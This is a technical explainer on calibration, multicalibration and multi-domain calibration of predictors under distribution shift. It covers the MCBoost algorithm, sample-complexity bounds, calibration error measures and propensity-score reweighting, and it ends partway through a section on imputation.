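# Multicalibration and multi-domain calibration: when calibrated predictions stay calibrated under distribution shift

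## Calibration, groups and kinds of shift

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days to which she gives a 60% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. The same standard applies to any program that outputs probabilities, such as a model that estimates a patient's risk of disease or a borrower's chance of repaying a loan. Such a program, called a predictor, learns from labelled cases, whose outcomes are already known. People then use it on other cases, often from another place or a later year. A predictor that was calibrated on the first population (the source) can be badly miscalibrated on the second (the target). Since about 2021, researchers have asked whether stricter forms of calibration, which must hold in many subgroups or at several data sources at once, persist after such a change.

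### Calibration and its limits

Write $X$ for the recorded features of a case, $Y$ for its outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and $f(X)$ for the predicted probability. The predictor $f$ is calibrated on a population if, for every value $v$ that it outputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid f(X)=v\,]=v .$$

The left-hand side is the average outcome among the cases with prediction $v$. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use the decision to carry an umbrella to show why calibration is useful in practice. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would take the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 0.1. If the forecast is calibrated, applying the same rule to it is the best strategy for someone who has only the forecast.

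Calibration alone is still a weak requirement. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, with outcome rates of 0.4 and 0.8. A predictor that outputs 0.6 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, because 0.6 is the average outcome across the population. Always predicting the average outcome is calibrated in any population. A second predictor, which outputs 0.4 for the first group and 0.8 for the second, is also perfectly calibrated but clearly more useful. Its expected squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the constant predictor. The constant predictor lacks what forecasters call sharpness, and anyone who trains for calibration has to require sharpness separately.

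Real predictors are rarely calibrated exactly, so researchers measure how far off they are. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE}(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\lvert\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)]-f(X)\,\rvert\,\big].$$

With a finite sample, few cases share exactly the same prediction, so in practice one sorts the predictions into bins. One then takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

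ECE can change sharply when the predictions barely change. If the constant predictor instead outputs 0.599 for the first group and 0.601 for the second, nobody would act differently on the forecasts, but the ECE by the formula above jumps from 0 to 0.199, since the two groups now have different predicted values and each is off by about 0.2. Ten equal bins also give an estimate of 0.199, because 0.6 is the edge between two bins, but four equal bins give zero, because both values fall into the same bin. Gopalan and Hu count this sensitivity among the main defects of ECE. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) object to binning because wide bins average away noise but hide how the error varies with the predicted value, while narrow bins show this variation but leave more noise. They prefer a measure that needs no bins and adds up the differences between outcomes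 and predictions in order of predicted value. Despite these problems, ECE is still widely used.

### What changes when the population changes

Now move the two predictors to a target population in which 90% of people belong to the second group. Nothing has changed inside either group. The overall rate becomes

$$0.1\times 0.4+0.9\times 0.8=0.76 .$$

The constant predictor still outputs 0.6, which is 0.16 too low for the target population overall. The predictor that was right in each group is still right. Of the people to whom it gives 0.8, 80% have the outcome, and its average prediction in the target is 0.76. Checking overall calibration on the source could not have distinguished the two predictors, however large the sample.

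This is a case of covariate shift. The mix of features differs between source and target, and the outcome given the features does not:

$$P_T(X)\neq P_S(X),\qquad P_T(Y\mid X)=P_S(Y\mid X),$$

where $S$ stands for source and $T$ for target. In concept shift the second equation fails, so $P_T(Y\mid X)\neq P_S(Y\mid X)$. Suppose the outcome rate in the second group falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in the target. The group-by-group predictor is then wrong by 0.3 on everyone in that group, and the labelled source data contain no hint of it.

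The kind of shift depends partly on which features the data include. Suppose group membership is missing from the features and can't be inferred from them. The move from a half-and-half population to a 90% one then looks like concept shift, because people with identical records had the outcome 60% of the time before and have it 76% of the time now. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, give missing variables and confounding as reasons why concept shift is especially common in tabular data. Assuming pure covariate shift therefore also means assuming that the recorded features are rich enough, which is hard to verify without outcomes from the target population.

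Under covariate shift there is a standard way to translate between the two populations. The density ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

measures how much more common a case with features $x$ is in the target than in the source. In the example it is $0.1/0.5=0.2$ for the first group and $0.9/0.5=1.8$ for the second. Weighting source cases by $w$ turns a source average into a target average, and indeed $0.5\times0.2\times0.4+0.5\times1.8\times0.8=0.76$. The method requires that the source contain every kind of case found in the target. A third group that never appears in the source has no finite weight, and no reweighting can recover its outcome rate.

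### Groups, and functions that stand for them

The requirement that predictions be calibrated within many groups came from work on fairness, which did not consider population shift. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) start with a lender whose applicants include a disadvantaged community, most of whose members are unlikely to repay. A learning algorithm that predicts the community's average repayment rate for every member is perfectly calibrated on the community, but members who would repay don't get loans. This can happen even when calibration is checked separately for a few protected groups. Checking every possible subset would prevent it, but that amounts to requiring perfect predictions, which no learner can achieve from a small sample.

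Their compromise is to fix a large family of groups that a simple computation can identify from the data, such as all combinations of four attributes or all small decision trees. The groups may overlap and need not involve legally protected traits. The predictor must be calibrated on every group in the family. A predictor that outputs the true probabilities always meets this requirement, so the requirement, unlike some other fairness criteria, does not conflict with accuracy. According to the same paper, it addresses unfairness that arises while an algorithm learns from data, but not unfairness already in the data.

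To write the requirement down, represent each group by a group function $c$, with $c(x)=1$ for members and $c(x)=0$ for everyone else, and let $\mathcal{C}$ be the chosen class of such functions. The weaker criterion, multiaccuracy, asks that predictions be right on average in each group. For every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$,

$$\big\lvert\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(X)\,(Y-f(X))\,]\,\big\rvert\le\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. Multicalibration asks for the same at each predicted value separately. For every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every value $v$,

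$$\big\lvert\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(X)\,(Y-v)\mid f(X)=v\,]\,\big\rvert\le\alpha .$$

The constant predictor from the example fails both. For the second group the first expression comes to $0.5\times(0.8-0.6)=0.1$, where 0.5 is the group's share of the population. Multiplying by this share shrinks the errors of small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population and its predictions are off by 0.3 on average, the expression comes to only 0.003, which is within most tolerances. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues average within each group instead, so the errors of small groups are not scaled down, but their learning results then require every group to make up at least some minimum share of the population.

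A multiaccurate predictor can still be miscalibrated. For example, a predictor could assign 0.4 to everyone in the first group and, in the second, 1.0 to a randomly chosen half and 0.6 to the rest. Its average prediction in the second group is the correct 0.8, so it is multiaccurate for both groups, but only 80% of the people given 1.0 have the outcome. In the 90% target, its average prediction is still correct at 0.76, but its ECE is 0.18. An analyst could safely use this predictor to estimate a region's death rate, but a doctor could not safely use it to make a decision about one patient.

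The link to population shift appears once group functions may take values other than 0 and 1. A real-valued $c$ gives some cases more weight than others, and the density ratio $w$ is just such a weighting. Put $c=w$ in the multiaccuracy condition, and under covariate shift the source average becomes a target average:

$$\mathbb{E}_S[\,w(X)\,(Y-f(X))\,]=\mathbb{E}_T[\,Y-f(X)\,].$$

For the constant predictor, the left side is $0.5\times0.2\times(-0.2)+0.5\times1.8\times0.2=0.16$, which is its error in the target. A predictor that is multiaccurate for a class containing $w$ therefore gets the target average right to within $\alpha$. With multicalibration, the same step works at each value $v$, so the predictor remains calibrated in the target.

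These guarantees have different requirements. *HappyMap* (2023) points out that multiaccuracy is already enough for the target average, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) likewise splits its covariate shift theorem into one part about the target error and another about whether multicalibration carries over. For multicalibration to carry over, Wu and colleagues assume that the class also contains each group function multiplied by the density ratio, so that the guarantee still covers every group after the shift.

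This helps even if $w$ is not known in advance. In the example, any target that mixes the two groups has a density ratio equal to $a$ on the first group and $b$ on the second, so a predictor that is right in both groups is right in every mixture. With a tolerance of $\alpha$ on each group, the error in the target average can grow to $(a+b)\,\alpha$. For two equal groups, that is never more than $2\alpha$. But if the second group made up 1% of the source and 90% of the target, $b$ would be 90, and a tolerance that looked strict on the source would guarantee almost nothing on the target. The protection therefore depends on whether the class can express the shift that occurs and on how rare the target's typical cases were in the source.

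### One word, several criteria

Papers in this field use the word "multicalibration" for conditions of different strength. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the use of group functions for unseen populations, defines it by the formula given above for multiaccuracy, with no conditioning on the predicted value. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that this is the weaker variant. The paper's main theorem concerns the target average and does not guarantee that individual predictions are calibrated in the target.

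Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, order several of the criteria by strength. They multiply the error by the group function and by a function of the prediction, and allowing a richer set of functions of the prediction gives a stronger criterion. Allowing only a constant gives multiaccuracy. Adding the prediction itself gives "degree-2" multicalibration, which already rules out overconfidence within a group. The predictor that split the second group into 1.0 and 0.6 fails it because $\mathbb{E}[c(X)f(X)(Y-f(X))]$ for that group is $-0.02$ instead of zero. Adding higher powers, and then all smooth functions, gives stronger criteria, and indicators of narrow bins of predicted values give full multicalibration. They want the weaker criteria because these can require fewer labelled cases. With more than two possible outcomes, the number required grows exponentially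 in the number of outcomes for full multicalibration, but not for the low-degree versions.

| Must be close to zero for every group function | Name |
|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}[c(X)(Y-f(X))]$ | "multi-AE" (accuracy in expectation) in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues; "multiaccuracy" in Gopalan and colleagues; "multicalibration" in Kim and colleagues |
| The above, and $\mathbb{E}[c(X)f(X)(Y-f(X))]$ | "degree-2 multicalibration" in Gopalan and colleagues |
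| $\mathbb{E}[c(X)(Y-v)\mid f(X)=v]$ at each $v$ | "multicalibration" in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues; "full multicalibration", with bins, in Gopalan and colleagues |
| $\mathbb{E}[h(X,Y)(Y-v)\mid f(X)=v]$, averaged over $v$ after squaring | "multicalibration with joint grouping functions" in Wu and colleagues |

The last row differs from the others because its group functions $h$ may depend on the outcome as well as the features, which lets them describe concept shift. However, a multicalibrated predictor may no longer exist. The true probabilities always satisfy the condition when $h$ depends only on the features, but if $h(x,y)=y$, only a predictor that knows every outcome in advance could satisfy it.

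### Several domains instead of many groups

A separate line of work began with concept shift. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a program that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the program learns to classify by landscape and fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature because its relationship to the label changes from place to place. Pooling the photographs hides this change, but keeping them separate by origin can reveal it, for example if 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore object to the habit of shuffling data from different origins together, which discards the evidence of which relationships are stable.

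They propose to keep the data sources (domains, or environments in their wording) separate and to look for a summary $\Phi(X)$ of the features that means the same thing in each. With squared error as the measure of loss, the condition is that

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid\Phi(X)=h,\;E=e\,]$$

be the same for every domain $e$ in which the value $h$ occurs. A predictor built on such a summary is an invariant predictor. Their training method, invariant risk minimization, aims at this condition through an approximation, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* later showed that the practical version can miss natural invariances even on very simple problems.

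Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, connected this line to calibration. They imagine a classifier that gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness. In one hospital 85% of those patients turn out to be ill, in the other 95%. If the two hospitals contribute equally many such patients, the pooled data show perfect calibration at 0.9, just as the constant 0.6 looked perfect on the two groups. The gap between the hospitals suggests that whatever led the classifier to 0.9 means different things in different places. Multi-domain calibration forbids such gaps:

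$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid f(X)=v,\;E=e\,]=v\quad\text{for every training domain } e \text{ and every value } v \text{ that occurs in it.}$$

This condition is slightly stronger than invariance, which requires only that the outcome frequency among patients with prediction $v$ be the same in every hospital, not that it equal $v$. An invariant predictor can be made to meet the stronger condition simply by replacing each prediction with the outcome frequency among the patients who receive it.

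The condition resembles multicalibration with one group per hospital. But a group function in the original definition must be computable from a patient's features, which may not identify the patient's hospital. A predictor that outputs the true probability given the features in the pooled data therefore passes every test based on feature-defined groups, but can still fail this one. As with groups, a predictor calibrated on each training domain is also calibrated on any mixture of those domains. Whether it stays calibrated at a hospital outside the mixture depends on what we assume about how hospitals differ.

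## How a predictor is calibrated on many overlapping groups

The usual way to produce a multicalibrated predictor is to start from an existing predictor, find a group in which its predictions are biased, correct them there, and repeat. The algorithm is called MCBoost, short for multicalibration boosting. Boosting builds a model as a sum of many simple ones, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.

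### Audit and correct

The starting predictor can be anything from a neural network to a constant. The analyst also needs labelled cases, split into two parts. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li give a general version of the algorithm. For yes/no outcomes and squared error, each pass goes as follows:

1. On the first part of the data, compute the residual $Y-f(X)$ of every case.
2. Fit a simple model $h$, the auditor, to the residuals. It may be a decision tree, a linear regression or a single constant for each group. Where $h$ is large, the predictor is too low.
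3. On the second part, compute
$$\Delta=\frac{\lvert\,\mathbb{E}[\,h(X)\,(Y-f(X))\,]\,\rvert}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\,h(X)^2\,]}} .$$
If the auditor offers several candidates, take the one with the largest numerator. Stop if $\Delta\le\alpha$.
4. Otherwise replace $f$ by $f+\eta h$, where $\eta$ is a step size, clip the result to the range from 0 to 1 if necessary, and go back to step 1.

Suppose a hospital predicts complications after surgery and checks its predictions on two overlapping groups, patients over 65 and smokers. A quarter of the patients belong to both groups, a quarter to neither, and a quarter to each group alone. The starting predictor gives every patient a risk of 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume there is enough data for the averages to be exact and that each correction removes the whole gap between a group's outcome rate and its average prediction.

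| | Neither | Over 65 only | Smoker only | Both | Gap, over 65 | Gap, smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | | |
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Pass 1: smokers +0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Pass 2: over 65 +0.15 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.075 |
| Pass 3: smokers −0.075 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.0375 | 0 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

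Smokers have complications 70% of the time, so the first pass adds 0.5 to their predictions. This also narrows the gap for patients over 65, half of whom smoke. The second pass closes the rest of that gap, but it raises the predictions of older smokers, so predictions for smokers are now too high on average. Because the groups overlap, correcting one opens a new gap in the other, each half the size of the last. For a group that makes up a share $\pi$ of the population and has a gap $g$, $\Delta$ equals $\sqrt{\pi}\,\lvert g\rvert$. $\Delta$ is 0.053 after the second pass and 0.027 after the third, so with $\alpha=0.05$ the algorithm stops after three corrections.

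### Why the corrections come to an end

Since one correction can partly undo another, it isn't obvious that the process always stops. The proof follows the squared error $\mathbb{E}[(Y-f(X))^2]$. Take a group function $c$ with values between −1 and 1 whose bias is above $\alpha$, so that $\mathbb{E}[c(X)(Y-f(X))]>\alpha$. (If the bias is negative, use $-c$.) Now add $\alpha c$ to the predictions. Expanding the square gives

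$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(Y-f-\alpha c)^2]=2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[c\,(Y-f)]-\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}[c^2]\;\ge\;2\alpha^2-\alpha^2=\alpha^2 .$$

Every correction therefore lowers the squared error by at least $\alpha^2$. Clipping doesn't raise the error, because it only moves predictions closer to the outcomes. The squared error is at most 1 at the start and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ corrections, or 400 for $\alpha=0.05$. A predictor that starts at 0.5 for everyone has a squared error of 0.25, so it needs at most 100 corrections for the same $\alpha$.

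The corrections in the table are larger than $\alpha$, and each lowers the squared error by exactly $\Delta^2$, which is 0.125 for the first, 0.011 for the second and 0.003 for the third. The bound of $1/\alpha^2$ is usually pessimistic. Ye and Li prove that if the auditor always finds a direction reasonably close to the worst one, the excess of the squared error over its final value shrinks geometrically, so the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. In the example, the excess falls by a factor of four with each pass after the first.

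The argument uses squared error only because its derivative is the residual. Deng, Dwork and Zhang show in *HappyMap* that the same proof works for other error terms, provided each is the derivative of a loss that is smooth enough and has a lower bound. They use this to audit prediction intervals, where the error term indicates whether the outcome fell inside the interval.

### From groups to slices of groups

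In the limit, the hospital's predictor is multiaccurate for both groups, but it is off by 0.1 for three quarters of the patients. The audit doesn't detect these errors because they cancel within each group. Among smokers, the prediction of 0.6 is too high for the younger patients and the prediction of 0.8 is too low for the older ones.

To get multicalibration, the auditor must check each predicted value separately. In place of $c(x)$ it uses the product $c(x)\cdot\mathbf{1}\{f(x)=v\}$, which equals 1 only for members of the group who receive the prediction $v$. Among smokers with a prediction of 0.8, the complication rate is 0.9, so the auditor now finds a gap of 0.1 and corrects it. Two more such corrections, for smokers at 0.6 and patients over 65 at 0.4, make every prediction equal to the true rate. Multicalibration doesn't guarantee this in general. If older non-smokers differed in some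 way that no audited function captures, a multicalibrated predictor could still give them all the same prediction.

The proof that the algorithm stops needs no change, since the product also lies between 0 and 1. The tolerance $\alpha$ matters more, though. Each of these slices holds a quarter of the patients, so $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{0.25}\times0.1=0.05$, and with $\alpha=0.05$ the algorithm would not have corrected the errors.

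The version of MCBoost that Kim and colleagues used sorts predictions into buckets, fits a separate auditor to the residuals in each, and corrects the bucket where it finds the largest violation.

### The cost of looking for violations

The bound on the number of corrections does not include the work of finding them. The search is trivial with two groups. But if each group is defined by the values of four out of 100 yes/no attributes, such as "female, over 65, smoker, not diabetic", there are about 63 million groups, and checking them one at a time means going through all of them on every pass.

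A learning algorithm could do better by directly finding a group with a large violation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that finding such a group amounts to weak agnostic learning, a known problem in which a learner is given labeled cases and must find a rule that correlates somewhat with the labels whenever some rule in the class correlates strongly. "Agnostic" means that the learner assumes nothing about where the labels came from. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues build the labels from the current predictor's calibration errors, so any miscalibrated group corresponds to a rule that correlates with them. The algorithm can use the rule the learner returns as a correction even if that rule is outside the class.

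They also prove the converse, that any fast algorithm for obtaining multicalibrated predictors for a class of groups can be turned into a fast weak agnostic learner for the same class. Agnostic learning is known to be hard, and under standard cryptographic assumptions the time needed must in general grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

In practice, people search for remaining bias by fitting a tree or a regression to the residuals, but this can miss bias that exists. Ye and Li assume that at every pass the auditor achieves at least a fraction $\kappa$ of the largest possible $\Delta$. When the algorithm stops, the remaining bias is then at most $2\alpha/\kappa$ for any function whose mean square is at most 1. With $\alpha=0.05$, this bound is 0.2 if $\kappa=0.5$ and 1 if $\kappa=0.1$. A bound of 1 is uninformative for predictions between 0 and 1. Nobody can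 determine $\kappa$ from the data without solving the hard search problem, so the strength of the guarantee is unknown.

### How many labelled cases it takes

As the number of groups grows, the data needed grows more slowly than the computing time. Estimating the bias of every group on a fixed list at once requires a sample that grows with the logarithm of the list's length, which is about 18 for the 63 million groups.

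The slices depend on the data, because the earlier corrections determine which patients have a prediction of 0.8, and those corrections depended on the data. The list is therefore no longer fixed in advance, and the standard argument fails. Drawing new cases at every pass fixes this, but it multiplies the number of cases needed by the number of passes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead answer each query in a differentially private way, which limits the influence of any single record on the answers and allows the same data to be reused. If every group makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, their method needs on the order of $\log\lvert\mathcal{C}\rvert/(\alpha^{5.5}\gamma^{1.5})$ cases, compared with $\log\lvert\mathcal{C}\rvert/(\alpha^{6}\gamma^{6})$ under the naive analysis.

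The smallest sample with which any method could succeed remained unknown until *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026). It measures the error by the ECE in the worst group, with each group's errors scaled by its share of the population:

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\sum_v\Big\lvert\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,c(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X)=v\}\,(Y-v)\,\big]\Big\rvert\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

Multicalibration with error $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as some power of $1/\varepsilon$. Ordinary calibration needs only about $\varepsilon^{-2}$, since one can estimate the overall average and predict it for everyone. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many cases for multicalibration, compared with four times as many for ordinary calibration. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ the two powers are 8,000 and 400, but the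 actual requirements also depend on constants that these rates omit.

A rough count explains the third power. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the predictor uses about $1/\varepsilon$ different values, each of which may be too high or too low. This gives about $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ patterns of error for every group, a number whose logarithm is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Estimating each pattern to within $\varepsilon$ contributes the remaining factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

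To show that no method can do better, the paper constructs a hard case with $m$ kinds of patient, where $m$ is roughly $1/\varepsilon$, and outcome rates that rise from one kind to the next in small, unknown steps. Any predictor that is multicalibrated on a modest set of groups must be close to the true rate for most kinds. Telling apart two rates that differ by $1/m$ takes about $m^2$ patients of that kind, so doing this for most of the $m$ kinds takes about $m^3$ patients, or roughly $1/\varepsilon^3$.

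When the number of groups is fixed, the rate goes back to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, because the groups divide the population into a fixed number of cells, like the four in the hospital example, and one can estimate the outcome rate in each cell. But twenty groups can produce over a million cells, so the constant multiplying $\varepsilon^{-2}$ may be enormous.

The methods that reach $\varepsilon^{-3}$ produce randomized predictors, which may give two identical patients different risk scores. A hospital might reasonably object to this. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* also lists rates for predictors that always give the same answer to the same case. The best of these is $\varepsilon^{-7}$, for the original 2017 algorithm, so avoiding randomness with the known methods takes many more samples when $\varepsilon$ is small.

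Predicting more than an average requires even more cases. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hospital predicting the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay. Suppose one kind of patient always stays one day and another always stays two. The variance is zero for each kind but 1/4 for the two together, so no predictor of variance alone is calibrated on both kinds and on the whole population. If the predictor also outputs the mean, the two kinds get different predictions and the conflict disappears. For $k \geq 2$ such linked quantities, Lu and colleagues show that the number of cases must grow as $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$, again up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore requires about 16 times as many cases when predicting the mean and variance, and about 32 times as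 many when predicting skewness too. The number of groups affects their upper bound only through a separate term, $\varepsilon^{-2}\log\lvert\mathcal{C}\rvert$.

Ye and Li state a requirement for MCBoost that grows only as $1/\alpha^2$, plus logarithmic terms, if the audited class is simple enough. Their $\alpha$ limits the bias of one audited function at a time, whereas the worst-group ECE adds up the errors at all predicted values, so this rate can't be compared directly with the cubic one.

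### What the procedure converges to

Ye and Li show that, with unlimited data, unlimited iterations and suitable step sizes, the algorithm approaches the predictor with the lowest expected loss among all those of the form $f^{(0)}+\sum_j\eta_j h_j$, where $f^{(0)}$ is the starting predictor and the $h_j$ are auditor outputs. For squared error, this limit is the ordinary projection of the true probabilities onto $f^{(0)}+\mathcal{F}$, where $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the combinations $\sum_j\eta_j h_j$ and everything they can approximate. In the last row of the table, for example, the predictor with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.4$ comes closest to the true rates among all those of the form $0.2+a\cdot(\text{over 65})+b\cdot(\text{smoker})$.

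A projection leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with everything in the space it projects onto. The limit is therefore unbiased with respect to every function in $\mathcal{F}$, including functions the auditor never tried. For example, an auditor that only tests single age thresholds tests "over 40" and "over 60" but never "between 40 and 60". The guarantee still covers that group because it is the difference between the first two. With enough thresholds, sums can approximate any reasonable function of age. Under covariate shift, the density ratio then only has to lie in the larger class.

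Which additional groups are covered depends on the form of the class. A fixed list of groups extends coverage only to weighted sums of its members, and no weighted sum of "over 65" and "smoker" singles out the patients who are both. An auditor that tests one threshold on one feature at a time has the same limitation, however long it runs, unless it also works within slices of the predictions. Trees with two or more levels can represent the combination directly.

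In practice, the algorithm always stops early, so the bound on a function's bias grows with the function's size. A function that puts a weight of 50 on a small group therefore gets a weak guarantee, even though it belongs to $\mathcal{F}$.

### Accuracy and early stopping

The stopping proof shows that every correction lowers the squared error on the population, so calibrating on more groups should never make a predictor less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that for any collection of predictors there is a multicalibrated one whose expected squared distance from the true probabilities exceeds that of the best in the collection by less than $6\alpha$. For $\alpha=0.05$ this allows an excess of 0.3, while predicting 0.5 for everybody gives an expected squared distance of at most 0.25. The more useful part of their result is that if calibration changes a predictor a lot, it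 must make the predictor more accurate.

With limited data, the corrections also fit noise. Ye and Li examine this in simulations with five continuous features and two yes/no features that define four demographic groups. A random forest often had a lower overall error than a linear model but a larger bias within groups, so accuracy did not ensure calibration. They then corrected a linear starting model with tree auditors. At the best stopping point, the corrected model had a lower squared error than the uncorrected one, but ordinary boosting without groups or buckets had an even lower error. More groups and finer buckets improved calibration but slightly raised the error, mostly when they split the data into many small cells. Ye and Li call this a trade-off between calibration and risk. The population argument has no such trade-off, so noise in the small cells is probably the main cause.

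The analyst should therefore stop before the algorithm runs out of violations in the training data. In the simulations, the best stopping point depended on the sum of all step sizes up to that point and hardly at all on the size of each step. With more data, it came later and the range of acceptable stopping points was wider. Choosing the stopping point by three-fold cross-validation worked well throughout. Rules that stop after a run of passes without improvement did slightly worse because they set aside extra data for monitoring.

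The number of buckets affected bias within groups much less than the choice of auditor and its access to group membership. An auditor that could only add a constant in each bucket did little to reduce this bias unless the analyst also split the data by group. Without access to the group features, even auditors that used trees brought almost no improvement, because the remaining features did not distinguish the groups. These findings all come from one simulated design, which does not establish how far they apply to large neural networks.

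### Measuring the error that remains

The sum over predicted values in the worst-group ECE is hard to estimate from a sample. Suppose a predictor is perfectly calibrated and all its predictions are close to 0.5. With 1,000 cases in ten equal bins, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.04 between predictions and outcomes. With 100 bins of ten cases each, the average gap is about 0.12. An analyst who did not know this would conclude that the predictor is poorly calibrated, especially when using finer bins. Auditing many groups makes the problem worse, because small groups have few cases per bin and the group with the largest measured error is often just the one with the most noise.

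Guy and colleagues, who work at Meta, base their bin-free measure on the Kuiper statistic. Sort the $n$ cases by prediction, from lowest to highest, and keep a running total of outcomes minus predictions:

$$C_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{j}(Y_i-f(X_i)),\qquad D=\max_j C_j-\min_j C_j ,$$

with $C_0=0$. If the predictor is calibrated, the total wanders around zero. If it is too low over some range of predictions, the total climbs throughout that range. $D$ equals the largest net error over any interval of predictions, so the data choose the interval. Like ECE, the statistic can still jump when the predictions barely change, though in the earlier example with 0.599 and 0.601 it rises only to 0.10, half as far as ECE.

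For many groups, Guy and colleagues compute $D_k$ in each group $k$ and divide it by $\sigma_k$, the standard deviation that the final total would have if the predictor were calibrated there. Their measure is

$$M=\max_k\; D_k\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_k},$$

where $k=0$ stands for the whole population. If predictions are spread similarly in all groups, the factor $\sigma_0/\sigma_k$ is the square root of the group's share. A group with 1% of the cases gets a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in the share-weighted definition of multicalibration and 1 if every group counts equally.

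Census data from 134,094 Californian households show what happens without this factor. Researchers used a model to predict whether a household has a tablet computer, then recalibrated it with isotonic regression, which replaces each prediction with an observed frequency without reversing the order of the predictions. The share of wrong classifications fell from 24.9% to 24.3%, and $M$ fell from 0.057 to 0.017. The unweighted maximum rose from 0.41 to 0.53, although the predictor improved by every other measure. In the groups that produced these maxima, a perfectly calibrated predictor would have scored about 0.2 on average by chance alone.

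Because of the weighting, a group with 1% of the population and a Kuiper statistic of 0.3 contributes only 0.03 to $M$, and a moderate error in the whole population can hide it. Guy and colleagues accept this because they think people fix the large errors first. Someone auditing a predictor to protect small groups may want to see those groups' values separately.

Isotonic regression doesn't use group information, yet it also did well on the group measure. In a smaller sample from Orange County, it reduced $M$ for a boosted-tree model from 0.072 to 0.039, measured on the worst of about 1,000 automatically generated groups. A method meant for multicalibration, which refits a model three times with its own earlier predictions as an extra feature, reached only 0.067 to 0.130, depending on the model. On a second dataset, about donors to a veterans' charity, refitted decision trees were often the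 best or nearly the best, with isotonic regression close behind. None of these methods is the MCBoost algorithm of Ye and Li, so the results don't show how well it would do. They do mean that an experiment comparing MCBoost only with an uncorrected predictor can't show that auditing groups caused the gain.

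## Death rates and voter turnout in populations the predictor never saw

An analyst often needs only an average, such as the death rate in a region or the share of its residents who vote. Kim and colleagues studied whether one predictor, fitted to labelled data from a single source, can estimate such averages for many target populations. Their example is a medical study at one hospital whose findings other hospitals want to apply to their own patients. The other hospitals know their patients' features but not yet the outcomes. A random national sample would be better than data from one hospital, but it would cost far more.

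### New weights for every target

The standard method for this problem is propensity-score reweighting. Weighting source cases by the density ratio $w$ gives the target average, but with ten features nobody can estimate $w$ by counting how often each combination occurs. The propensity score turns the estimation into an ordinary prediction task. The analyst pools equal numbers of people from the source and the target, ignores the outcomes, and fits a model that predicts which population each person came from. The propensity score $e(x)$ is the probability that a person with features $x$ came from the source, and its odds give the density ratio:

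$$\frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)}=\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}=w(x).$$

In the earlier example, the second group grew from half of the population to 90%. The pooled sample contains five first-group people from the source for every one from the target, so $e=0.833$ and the ratio is 0.2, as before. For the second group, $e=0.357$ and the ratio is 1.8. Unequal sample sizes multiply every ratio by the same constant, which cancels when the analyst divides by the sum of the weights.

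The last step is to average the labelled source outcomes using these weights. The model for $e$ is usually a logistic regression, so the log of the density ratio is linear in the features. If the true ratio has that form, reweighting gives the right target average, apart from sampling error. As before, the method also requires covariate shift (which statisticians call ignorability) and a source that contains every kind of person found in the target. Kim and colleagues mention studies of job training, hormone therapy and HIV treatment that used the method.

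Because $w$ depends on the target, each new target needs a new fit. A hundred hospitals would need a hundred samples of patient records and a hundred regressions. The last step also uses the labelled source records, so the original researchers must either share them or do the calculation for every hospital. In a talk about the work, Kim and colleagues object that this puts the burden on the target communities, some of which lack the resources.

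### One predictor for all targets

The alternative is imputation, in which the original study publishes a predictor $f$ and each hospital averages its predictions over its own patients. Nobody has to share source records or fit a model of the shift. But an ordinary predictor may give the wrong average, as the constant 0.6 did in the same example.

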